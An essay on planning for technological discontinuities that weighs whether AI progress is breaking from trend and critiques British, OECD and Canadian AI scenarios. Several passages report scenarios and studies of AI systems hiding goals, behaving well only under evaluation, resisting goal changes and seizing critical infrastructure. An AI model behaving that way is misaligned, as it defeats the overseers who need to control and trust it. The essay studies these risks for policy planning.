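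These objections are reasons to keep studying very hot climates, which researchers can do without claiming to know a likely route to them, but they don't make a tripling of emissions believable again. RCP8.5 was also easier to judge than most discontinuities, because it extended a fast trend that researchers could watch slow down year by year. A team judging an unprecedented breakthrough has no such trend to track.

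The energy modeller Jennifer Morris, whom Harvey interviewed, defends considering worst cases by comparing it to buying insurance, which people do to protect against the worst outcomes rather than the likely ones. But people also look at the premium, so the comparison needs some numbers.

### What a filter costs and saves

All the figures in this example are invented. A government reviews 100 proposed breaks, of which 4 will happen. Planning for any one of them costs 1 unit. If a break happens and the government has planned for it, the plan averts a loss of L units. The net benefit is

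(real breaks planned for × L) − (all breaks planned for × 1)

A strict filter passes 5 of the 100 futures, including 1 real break. A loose filter passes 40, including 3 real breaks. The table also includes a government that plans for all 100.

| | Strict filter | Loose filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks planned for | 5 | 40 | 100 |
| False alarms | 4 | 37 | 96 |
| Misses | 3 | 1 | 0 |
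| Net benefit if L = 10 | 5 | −10 | −60 |
| Net benefit if L = 17.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | −30 |
| Net benefit if L = 50 | 45 | 110 | 100 |

The strict and loose filters break even when

L − 5 = 3L − 40

which gives L = 17.5. Below that the strict filter does better, and above it the loose one does, even though 37 of the loose filter's 40 plans are wasted. Once L exceeds 60, the government should plan for all 100.

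The reason is clearer from the 35 extra breaks that the loose filter lets through. Two of them are real, so each has a chance of about 6%. Planning for a break is worthwhile when its probability multiplied by the averted loss exceeds the cost of the plan:

p × L > c, or p > c / L

With a cost of 1, the threshold is 10% if L is 10, and 2% if L is 50. Whether to discard a future therefore depends on the stakes as well as the likelihood. A team that asks only whether a future is plausible will apply the same standard to a break that would spoil one year's budget and one that would bring down the state.

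The same formula applies to Schnaars's figure. If one forecast in five comes true, acting on all of them is worthwhile whenever a success is worth more than five times the cost of acting on one forecast. An 80% failure rate is therefore a good reason not to build a moving pavement based on a magazine article, but a poor reason to ignore a cheap precaution against something serious.

False alarms may do more harm than wasting a plan, as the climate researchers found. Suppose each one also loses planners 1 unit of credibility. The strict filter's net benefit becomes L − 9 and the loose filter's 3L − 77, so the break-even loss rises from 17.5 to 34. Planners who expect ministers to stop listening after a few false alarms have a reasonable argument for a strict filter.

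### Very large imagined losses

Under the formula, if somebody claims that a break would cause a loss of a million units and that planning would avert it, the threshold falls to one in a million. Hardly anyone can say with confidence that a strange future is less likely than that, so a lobbyist could win funding for any precaution by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. However little you trust the stranger, some promise is big enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

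L measures the loss a plan would avert, which may be far smaller than the damage the break would do. If nobody knows how to prepare for a catastrophe, a plan for it would avert almost none of the damage. Anyone who advocates such a plan should have to explain what it would change.

They should also have to defend the probability separately from the loss. A frightening story tends to raise estimates of both, and Tetlock's specialists inflated the chances of futures they had just read about. Insurers can price fire cover because they have records of many fires. Nobody has such records for a discontinuity that has never happened, so Morris's comparison with insurance is weakest for the strangest futures.

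A limited budget also imposes some discipline. A government with 10 units to spend can't fund the loose filter's 40 plans, so it has to rank them by p × L / c. Each far-fetched disaster then competes with the others, including those that would call for the opposite precaution. But a lobbyist can still get a plan to the top of the ranking by inventing a big enough loss.

Some planners would rather ignore anything below a minimum probability, which is roughly what Van Vuuren and colleagues do when they require a "non-negligible likelihood". That stops the lobbyist, but it brings back a filter that leaves out the stakes. With a minimum of 1%, a government would plan for a break with a 1.1% chance and an avertable loss of 100 units, or 1.1 units on average, but ignore one with a 0.9% chance and an avertable loss of 1,000 units, or 9 units on average.

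## Has AI progress been discontinuous?

A planner who weighs costs against benefits still needs to know how likely an AI breakthrough is. They can estimate this partly from how often other technologies have broken from their trends and whether AI has already done so. AI's record also helps explain why past foresight failed. If AI advanced along steady trends, teams that failed to see it coming made the same mistake as the energy modellers who underestimated solar power. They needed to extrapolate the trend, and a looser plausibility filter would not have made them do so.

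### Measuring the size of a break

Researchers can express a discontinuity as the number of years of ordinary progress that arrived early:

size in years = (actual level − level expected from the trend) / earlier yearly rate

Suppose a measure has been rising by 2 points a year and then goes from 50 to 74 in a single year. It would have reached 52 on trend, so it is 22 points above trend, which is 11 years of progress at the earlier rate.

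For a quantity that grows by a constant factor, the same sum works on logarithms:

size in years = log(actual / expected) / log(yearly growth factor)

A jump to ten times the expected level equals 116 years of progress at the previous rate if the quantity had been growing by 2% a year, but only 3.3 years if it had been doubling every year. Measured this way, even a very large jump may look small in a field that already moves fast.

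### How often technologies break from their trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) applies this measure to 38 trends, from bridge spans to chess programs. It counts a break as substantial if it equals at least 10 years of progress and as large if it equals at least 100. It found 88 substantial breaks, 39 of them large, across 20 of the 38 trends.

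Many of the earlier trends were too irregular to show what ordinary progress would have looked like. Only 14 of the large breaks stood out clearly, and they came from ten events. Nuclear weapons increased the energy released per weight of explosive by about as much as 7,000 years of ordinary progress would have.

The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain breaks, so they treat their rates as a loose upper bound. On average, a trend had about 0.001 large, clear breaks per year, which is roughly a 1% chance of a break per decade. At that probability, planning for a break in one particular trend pays only if the plan would avert a loss more than 100 times its cost. But governments depend on many technologies. If 50 independent trends each had a 1% chance, the chance of at least one break in a decade would be 1 − 0.99^50, or 39%.

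The result also depends on what the researchers measured and which curve they extended. Of 16 trends in a single product feature, such as the height of buildings, 13 had a substantial break, compared with only two of the six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product worked. Two measures of British warship size show 17 breaks in total if the earlier trend is treated as a straight line or an exponential, but none if it is treated as a hyperbola, which steepens faster than an exponential.

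AI Impacts found no ten-year break in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. It also found none in image recognition in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the main competition and started the deep learning boom. However, the AlexNet comparison used only two years of earlier results, which is very little for judging a trend.

### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

The case for steady AI progress once relied heavily on scaling laws. Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a language model's loss falls smoothly as its developers add computing power, data and size. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

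loss = −average of log(probability the model gave to each word that came next)

Models predict "tokens", which are words or pieces of words. Ten times the computing power cut the loss by about 11%, and the pattern held over many tenfold increases.

Progress looked much less smooth in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), where Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks on which small models did no better than chance and models above a certain size suddenly did well. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. For example, if a ten-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, raising accuracy per digit from 70% to 80%, 90% and 99% raises the share of correct answers from 3% to 11%, 35% and 90%.

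The reply matters to forecasters, who can extrapolate the smooth measure. It matters less to someone who needs the whole number to be correct, because an answer with one wrong digit is useless to them. So an AI trend can be smooth in its inputs (computing power, data and research effort) and still change abruptly in measured capability or in its effect on the world. Observers may notice the change at a different time from when it happens.

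### Faster slopes since 2024

The most widely cited measure of AI capability is the length of task that a model can complete. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's "time horizon" is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. The longest time horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though the researchers thought the trend might have sped up in 2024.

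More data supported that suspicion. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's later revision, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models. Over two years, the old seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 2^(24/7) ≈ 11, and the new one multiplies it by 2^(24/3.5) ≈ 116. A planner who extended the old trend would forecast a horizon about 11 times too low, while one who assumed no progress would forecast one about 116 times too low. Measured in doublings, extending the old trend would halve the error.

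Ten years of progress at the old rate is 17 doublings, so a ten-year discontinuity on this measure would require the horizon to jump from 50 minutes to about 60 years of full-time work. AI Impacts' thresholds are therefore too coarse for AI, and it is more useful to look for a lasting change of slope.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the benchmark isn't designed well enough to justify how much people rely on it. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, so raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Progress would appear to speed up as models crossed the easier range, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed it, so this can't explain the fast growth since then. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon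 trend* (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves were less reliable.

Other measures also suggest that progress sped up in 2024. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into an index and finds a 90% acceleration in April of that year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and tested how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. The best fit used separate lines for ordinary models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

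The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error (reinforcement learning). The fourth measure, which allowed models only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for it, so a break would have been hard to detect.

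Progress in Anthropic's models seems to have sped up later. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that the models' scores on the company's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 for METR's broader estimate and relays METR's view that AI's help with research probably caused most of the gain. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

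The break in Anthropic's scores may have a more ordinary explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still active after METR's assessment, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have been later to apply reinforcement learning on a large scale. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) shows that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits Anthropic's scores quite well. The break remains under both readings, but it is weaker evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

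### The fall in loss since February 2026

The sharpest change of slope is in loss, which had seemed regular. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. The estimate ranges from four to ten times depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

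If a trend becomes k times as steep, after t years progress is (k − 1) × t years ahead of the old trend. The last column of the table shows how long each new slope would have to continue to put AI ten years ahead.

| Measure | New slope / old slope | Start | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | 2 | 2024 | 10 |
| Epoch AI's index | 1.9 | April 2024 | 11 |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 | October 2025 | 11 |
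| OpenAI's loss | 7.1 | February 2026 | 1.6 |

By November 2026, OpenAI's loss was four to five years ahead of its old trend. But nine months is too short to show that the new slope will last, and the old slope may have been unusually gentle. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the break reflects delayed progress. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear. Techkoll reports METR's suggestion that this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat.

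General capability indexes show no break in early 2026 to match the one in loss. The reverse happened in 2024, when capability indexes showed a break and loss did not. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which takes place after the training stage that loss measures. Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but an incomplete guide to what models can do. A foresight team that tracked only one of these measures would have missed one of the breaks.

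### Mathematics in 2026

The clearest discontinuity is in solved mathematical problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for one year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

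At the earlier rate of less than one a year, 32 solutions would have taken more than 34 years, but they took half a year. The discontinuity is therefore at least 33 years, well past AI Impacts' first threshold. Easy refutations don't explain it, because counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

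Grossman (2026), in *Mathslopapocalypse*, reports that OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in October, then retracted three and revised 14 within a day. Those 17 are about 2% of the papers, so the discontinuity would remain even if a few more failed.

All-or-nothing scoring may explain part of the jump in solved problems. A problem counts only when it is completely solved, so if many famous problems are about equally hard for AI, a steadily improving model will solve them almost together. In mid-2025 the best models had matched the world's top school pupils at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The outcome for a foresight team would have depended on which trend it chose as the baseline. A team that extended the improvement in the models might have expected AI to solve famous problems at some point, while one that extended the yearly count of solved problems would have forecast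 about one for 2026.

Even close observers had little warning. In August, METR searched public records for signs of faster discovery. Its report, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), describes a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software flaws but only weak evidence of one in mathematics, where AI had helped to solve three problems from five well-known lists. Seven records of progress in algorithms showed no clear change. A careful horizon scan that month would probably have listed AI mathematics as a signal worth following, without suggesting that the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved by November.

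Observers also experienced the change differently. In April 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that, as far as he knew, language models had not made a single new discovery. Djbinder describes most mathematicians at the end of 2026 as shocked and disoriented. But in *Slow Maths*, Gallagher (2026), who heads the French Mathematical Society, recalls a series of small steps over a few months. Colleagues first asked ChatGPT to check a bibliography or proofread a calculation, then to do the calculation, and then to work out which calculation to do.

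### Did the inputs break too?

A sudden increase in computing power doesn't seem to explain these results. Kaplan writes that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that such improvements cut the computing power needed for a given capability about sixfold each year.

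Other estimates are much lower. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together that is a 44-fold gain over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. The experiment left out reinforcement learning and companies' secret methods, and some improvements only help in large models. None of these estimates shows a sudden break in algorithmic progress, though they are too rough to rule one out.

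Research effort is the input most likely to have changed abruptly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that growth sped up in both 2025 and 2026. The company warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a note listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions the increase still implies that AI has more than doubled what an individual Anthropic researcher can do.

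### The case for slow change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a sudden jump in AI capability need not cause sudden economic change. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people have to turn new methods into products and organisations have to rearrange their work around them. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, which took about forty years. If AI follows this path, planners will have time to react even to a breakthrough that nobody foresaw.

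Software security offers some evidence of a discontinuity. METR found that the OpenSSL project, whose software protects much internet traffic, disclosed six flaws in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. But across all software, the number of known flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have used rose by only 10%. Attacks can follow disclosure by months or years, so the gap may still close.

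Science as a whole had also changed less than the headlines suggested. Brand (2026) found in *Where is the acceleration of science?* that by June, research papers did not seem to contain more results, and mathematics papers had no fewer errors than in 2022. METR found that the number of new combinatorics papers per month had roughly doubled between January and July, but this does not necessarily mean that they added more knowledge.

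Revenue growth fits the slow view less well. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts revenue growth at the leading AI companies at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in 2026. Customers evidently aren't taking decades to buy AI, although buying it is easier than reorganising a hospital around it. Mathematics was also unusually easy to change quickly, because proofs don't need to be deployed.

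### Could automated research cause a sharp break?

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI development has few of these delays, since an AI company can immediately use a new model in its own research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which automation compresses many years of progress into months.

A simplified example shows how that could happen. Suppose AI does all the research, so each doubling of software efficiency also doubles the research done per month. The first doubling takes a year. New ideas get harder to find, so each further doubling needs more research than the last:

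- If it needs twice as much, every doubling takes a year and the trend stays steady.
- If it needs three times as much, each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the one before, and progress slows.
- If it needs only 1.5 times as much, each doubling takes 75% as long as the one before.

In the last case, the total time for all the doublings is

1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4 years

Taken literally, this means efficiency would become infinite after four years. Physical limits would stop the growth before then, but probably not before efficiency had risen far above the old trend. Because no single step in this process is a leap, a team that included the feedback in its model could reach a discontinuity by following cause and effect from the present, as Taylor required of scenarios inside the cone.

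The example leaves out experiments, which need computer chips as well as ideas. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and factories can't double the supply of chips every few months. If experiments limit progress, adding AI researchers will help less and less.

Past progress may also exaggerate what software can achieve alone. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some improvements became valuable only because companies were training larger models. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would not get that benefit. Davidson expects the effect to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs grow little in that time. But outsiders don't have the data to check, and Davidson wants the companies to publish it.

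## Do official AI scenarios leave out discontinuities?

Most governments, like other outsiders, lack the data to judge how fast AI research is speeding up. For years officials treated human-level AI as too distant to plan for. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the White House's National Science and Technology Council agreed with what it saw as the consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, though it also wanted industry to tell the government when major milestones were close.

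The US National Intelligence Council took a similar approach in *Global Trends*, its public reports on the next twenty years or so. The 2012 report discussed robots, self-driving vehicles and 3D printing, but its eight "black swans", which ranged from a severe pandemic to a solar storm, did not include an AI breakthrough. The 2021 report mentioned AI that might one day match or exceed human understanding and listed "runaway AI" among threats to human existence, but none of its five scenarios for 2040 centred on either. The council thus treated the extreme case much as Taylor had treated a democratic Soviet Union.

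### The British scenarios of 2023

Two years later, British officials included AGI in their main scenarios. According to the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), they worked quickly to have results ready for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and consulted more than 70 experts. They grouped 27 uncertainties under five headings: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. For each heading, they chose two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. At the low end of capability, generative AI improves gradually under human oversight. The high end is "Initial AGI", a system that can act without human input, improve itself and set its own goals.

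Officials tested the outcomes against each other and removed 19 of the 32 combinations, which they considered "particularly implausible or incoherent". Experts then voted to choose five diverse and interesting scenarios from the remaining 13. Only the first step was a plausibility filter. Because the experts were looking for contrast in the second, the vote probably helped the more extreme scenarios.

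AGI remained after both cuts, and two of the five scenarios have the top score for capability. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", open-source developers combine several narrow systems into autonomous agents, and the big companies take a few weeks to catch up. In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", a company launches a system as AGI shortly before 2030, and evaluators cannot tell whether it behaves well only because it recognises that they are testing it.

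The filter also let through combinations that went against expert opinion. Experts thought high capability fitted best with tightly controlled access and weak safety, yet "Unpredictable Advanced AI" has open access and "Knife's Edge" scores 4 out of 5 for safety. Experts also thought low capability fitted best with open access and weak safety, but the slowest scenario, "AI Disappoints", has controlled access and fairly good safety. Officials evidently deleted the combinations that seemed to fit worst without requiring those that seemed to fit best.

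Some experts thought the catastrophic outcomes that might follow from the Knife's Edge scenario were implausible by 2030. Others thought the scenario plausible enough to plan for, and officials kept it. A team that averaged the experts' scores might well have dropped it.

The office also commissioned workshops with 32 members of the public, who disagreed about whether Knife's Edge and AI Disappoints were plausible. Some found Knife's Edge quite plausible given the pace of change, and some thought AI Disappoints was realistic because earlier waves of excitement had come to nothing. The group was small, but the participants' views don't suggest that laypeople find an AGI future harder to believe than a slow one.

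Officials were much stricter with favourable scenarios. They deliberately left out any that was largely favourable, because most of the experts thought a good outcome would need government action. The scenarios assume no new British policy, so that departments can test their own policies against them. AI that arrives suddenly, works safely and benefits nearly everyone would also be a discontinuity, but this rule excluded it however plausible it was.

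The methods chapter does not list the 19 deleted combinations or give reasons for individual deletions, so it is hard to check how they differed from the rest. Half of the original 32 combinations included AGI, but outsiders cannot tell whether the filter removed those at a higher rate than the others.

### From wild card to Take-Off

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science replaced its 2023 scenarios with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The new set also has five scenarios, but it has six axes because officials separated job losses from general use of AI. Progress slows in two of the scenarios, continues in two and accelerates sharply in one, called "Take-Off". The table compares Take-Off with the most similar scenarios from 2023.

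| | Superintelligence wild card (2023) | Knife's Edge (2023) | Take-Off (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Beyond all humans at all tasks | Almost any task without special training | Beyond experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Self-improvement | Recursive, leading to an "intelligence explosion" | Perhaps possible, contained so far | Recursive, through automated AI research |
| Human control | Not described | In doubt | Failing, because the AI hides its goals |
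| Timing | Unlikely by 2030 | Shortly before 2030 | From 2029 |

Take-Off is a full scenario, and its content also differs from that of the old wild card. The wild card described a machine better than every human at everything. In Take-Off, AI systems have a large advantage over experts only in certain fields, and clinical trials still hold up new drugs. Take-Off is more specific about the danger. The leading system has picked up goals during training that its developers do not know about, a possibility the wild card did not mention. The developers dismiss the warning signs because they are racing China, and the system gains control of critical infrastructure.

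Officials say they merged Knife's Edge and Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off because the two overlapped. Their account of the changes does not mention the wild card. The 2026 set has no list of wild cards, and its glossary defines AGI but not superintelligence. The set does include AI that vastly outperforms experts at most cognitive tasks, but as a possible outcome in the 2030s of a different scenario, "Transformation Economy". Officials therefore moved recursive self-improvement into the main set but left its most extreme result until after 2030.

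Because the 2026 set merges the two older scenarios, AI reaches the top capability score only in a world where safety has the lowest score. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of a take-off by 2030, and a 30% chance that the AI would hide its goals if one happened. The chance of both is 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, so the scenario leaves out most of the 20%. A reader who finds hidden goals far-fetched may also dismiss the sudden acceleration that comes with them. Knife's Edge had a good safety score, so it separated the question of a take-off from the question of hidden goals.

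The timing is also conservative. In Transformation Economy, AI first matches most workers in 2029, and in Take-Off it first surpasses experts that same year. In Knife's Edge, AGI also arrives near the end of the period covered. No scenario in either set has a capability break of this size in 2027, which would give a department months to prepare instead of years. A late break makes a scenario easier to believe, because more can happen first, but it leaves out the case in which governments have the least time.

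### The OECD and Canada

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a similar exercise in February 2026. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) set out four classes of scenario, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They consider all four plausible and give no probabilities. They thank nine outside experts, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and report that the experts they consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict the pace of progress. The work is a staff paper and does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members.

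In the main version of "Progress Accelerates", AI matches or surpasses humans on most or all of nine abilities, from language to handling objects. The set includes the extreme case, AGI and superintelligence, as variations on this scenario rather than as main scenarios.

Hobbs and colleagues rate each AI ability from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every ability. AI that equals people in every ability and AI that far surpasses them would both score 5 throughout, so a planner who compared only the scores would miss the most important difference between the two variations.

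The British and OECD sets look alike partly because the same people worked on them. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, is among the outside experts thanked in the British update. Jonas Sandbrink of Britain's AI Security Institute contributed to the OECD paper, and the institute helped to produce the British update. Their agreement about what is plausible is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate teams would be.

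*Foresight on AI*, by Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight unit, has four scenarios: "AI everywhere all at once", "Wired for connection", "Algorithms in the shadows" and "Automation's ripples and riptides". Several of the illustrations are dated 2035. In one, a school fits its classrooms and desks with more than 20 cameras and sensors, and tells parents how much their child fidgets. In another, a landlord's software rejects a tenant partly because her brother visits at night to look after her son. Other people ask AI agents to choose whom they date.

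None of the first three scenarios depends on AGI. They are about how AI might change privacy, relationships and accountability. We can't assume that anyone rejected a sudden jump in AI capabilities as implausible, because the project's scope may have excluded it first. Still, a Canadian official who relied only on these scenarios would be poorly prepared for such a jump. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, goes much further. Its main finding is that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years.

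### Are the slowest scenarios still possible?

A plausibility filter has to set a lower limit on AI progress as well as an upper one. A sudden halt would also be a discontinuity, and planners who prepare for slow progress can waste money or act too late.

AI Disappoints, the slowest British scenario of 2023, was soon out of date. In 2030, its AI systems still struggle with complex reasoning and other multi-step tasks, and an "AI bust" in 2025 has driven investors away. But outside funding for AI companies more than tripled in 2025, according to the Government Office for Science. By February 2026 the best models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours, with a success rate of around 50%. The 2023 scenarios came closer with another event they placed in 2025. In "AI 'Wild West'", authoritarian states begin to sell capable AI worldwide at competitive prices, and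 in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had cost a fraction of what its Western rivals spent on training.

For the 2026 scenarios, officials raised the minimum level of AI capability, explaining that even the lowest score means AI substantially better than the systems of June 2026. The next table compares each part of their description of that score with the state of AI six months later.

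| Lowest capability score for 2030 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Constraints slow progress | No general slowdown so far |
| AI automates many digital tasks | Already true |
| AI struggles with longer, open-ended tasks | Partly true, though the tasks it can finish are getting longer |
| AI lacks full reliability | Still true |
| AI supports discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs" | Overtaken in mathematics, open in other sciences |
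| AI cannot learn continuously once deployed | No clear evidence that this has changed |

The first row does not yet show a failure, because progress in "Slow Burn", the slower of the two scenarios that use this score, slows only after 2028. The faster fall in pretraining loss since February 2026 is evidence against an early slowdown, but it cannot rule out a later one.

The part about breakthroughs is already wrong for mathematics, where AI helped to solve many problems in 2026. People still worked with the models, as on the Riemann hypothesis, so it could be argued that the models did not make these breakthroughs "autonomously". But OpenAI released papers on hundreds of open problems in a single month, and people probably did not supply the main idea for each. The description may still hold in other sciences, where Brand found little sign by June that research papers contained more results.

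Officials seem to have expected AI to take longer to outperform experts in mathematics. In their slow scenarios for 2030, AI outperforms experts in software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation, but it does so in mathematics only in the scenarios where progress continues. They had little warning, since METR's search in August still found only weak evidence that mathematical discovery had sped up.

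Much of Slow Burn could still come true, including its cautious employers, limited job losses and very little economic growth from AI. Only about one British firm in four used AI in 2026, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees did. AI could prove famous theorems while most offices change slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

The OECD's slowest scenario has become outdated faster. In "Progress Stalls", the best AI systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They can do some university-level mathematics but struggle with novel problems and lose track during longer tasks. They also form few lasting memories and cannot join smoothly in a group conversation. Robots manage only simple physical tasks in tightly controlled settings, and need extensive training and testing for anything more complex. The 2026 results contradict the scenario's description of mathematical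 ability, but the British officials still described similar limits on memory and physical work in June 2026.

Hobbs and colleagues assume that a stall would leave AI able to do tasks twice as long as it could when they wrote, which comes to 4 hours for software and 3 minutes for using a computer to reach a specific goal. Both figures are for tasks that AI completes more than half the time. The British figure for software is 12 hours as of February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out. This threefold gap is large, though the two numbers may not be strictly comparable because METR has revised its set of tasks.

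The next scenario up, "Progress Slows", was also behind events. In it, each doubling of task length takes 30% longer than the one before. If the first takes seven months, the time needed for n doublings is

7 × (1.3ⁿ − 1) / 0.3 months

This scenario starts software tasks at 2 hours, half the figure in the stall scenario. Counting from October 2025, the paper's evidence cutoff, the formula gives about 52 hours by mid-2030, which matches the paper's two days. The scenario would reach 12 hours after 2.6 doublings, or nearly 23 months, around September 2027. METR measured 12 hours about a year and a half before that date.

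These comparisons rule out a plateau at the 2025 level, unless companies withdraw their newer models, but they do not rule out a later one. Hobbs and colleagues compare a stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. AI progress could stop in the same way in 2027, at a much higher level than the paper describes.

### Did the filter delay the extreme case?

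The British record can be read as a case where the plausibility filter kept officials from taking an AI future seriously as early as they should have. In 2023 they put superintelligence among the wild cards. Two and a half years later, a main scenario included recursive self-improvement and an AI that resists control. In the meantime, departments had been testing their policies against the older scenarios.

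The other reading is that the filter worked. Officials dated their judgement, published the extreme case where departments could see it, suggested using it as a shock to test plans, and revised the scenarios when they had more evidence. That evidence included experiments in which AI systems deceived people or resisted changes to their goals, and rapid growth in the length of tasks AI could complete. Climate researchers had similar reasons for dropping RCP8.5, though they lowered their limit.

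A planner whose probabilities are sound should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision:

probability today = average of the probabilities expected tomorrow

If a planner gives AGI by 2030 a 10% chance but expects to say 20% next year whatever happens, the right figure today is 20%. A long series of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that officials are reacting too slowly. Between 2016 and 2026, official views moved in one direction, from "at least decades away" to a main scenario for 2029. But there were only a few revisions, they came from different governments, and all responded to the same technology. An unusually fast decade could also have surprised a sound forecaster several times.

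On the upper limit, the second reading fits the British documents better, because officials included AGI, self-improvement and deception in the main set in 2023 and set aside only the most extreme version as a wild card. No public record shows what departments would have done differently if officials had included that version too. The first reading fits the American documents better, because analysts in 2021 knew of runaway AI but built no scenario around it.

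Neither reading explains why the lower limits failed so quickly. Publication delay is a more likely cause. The first British report is dated January 2024, but officials say they published it in April 2025, about 15 months later. If the length of task AI can do doubles every seven months, a description of current AI that is 15 months old understates that length by a factor of about 4. If it doubles every 3.5 months, the factor is about 20. This error affects slow-progress scenarios most, because they are supposed to stay close to the present.

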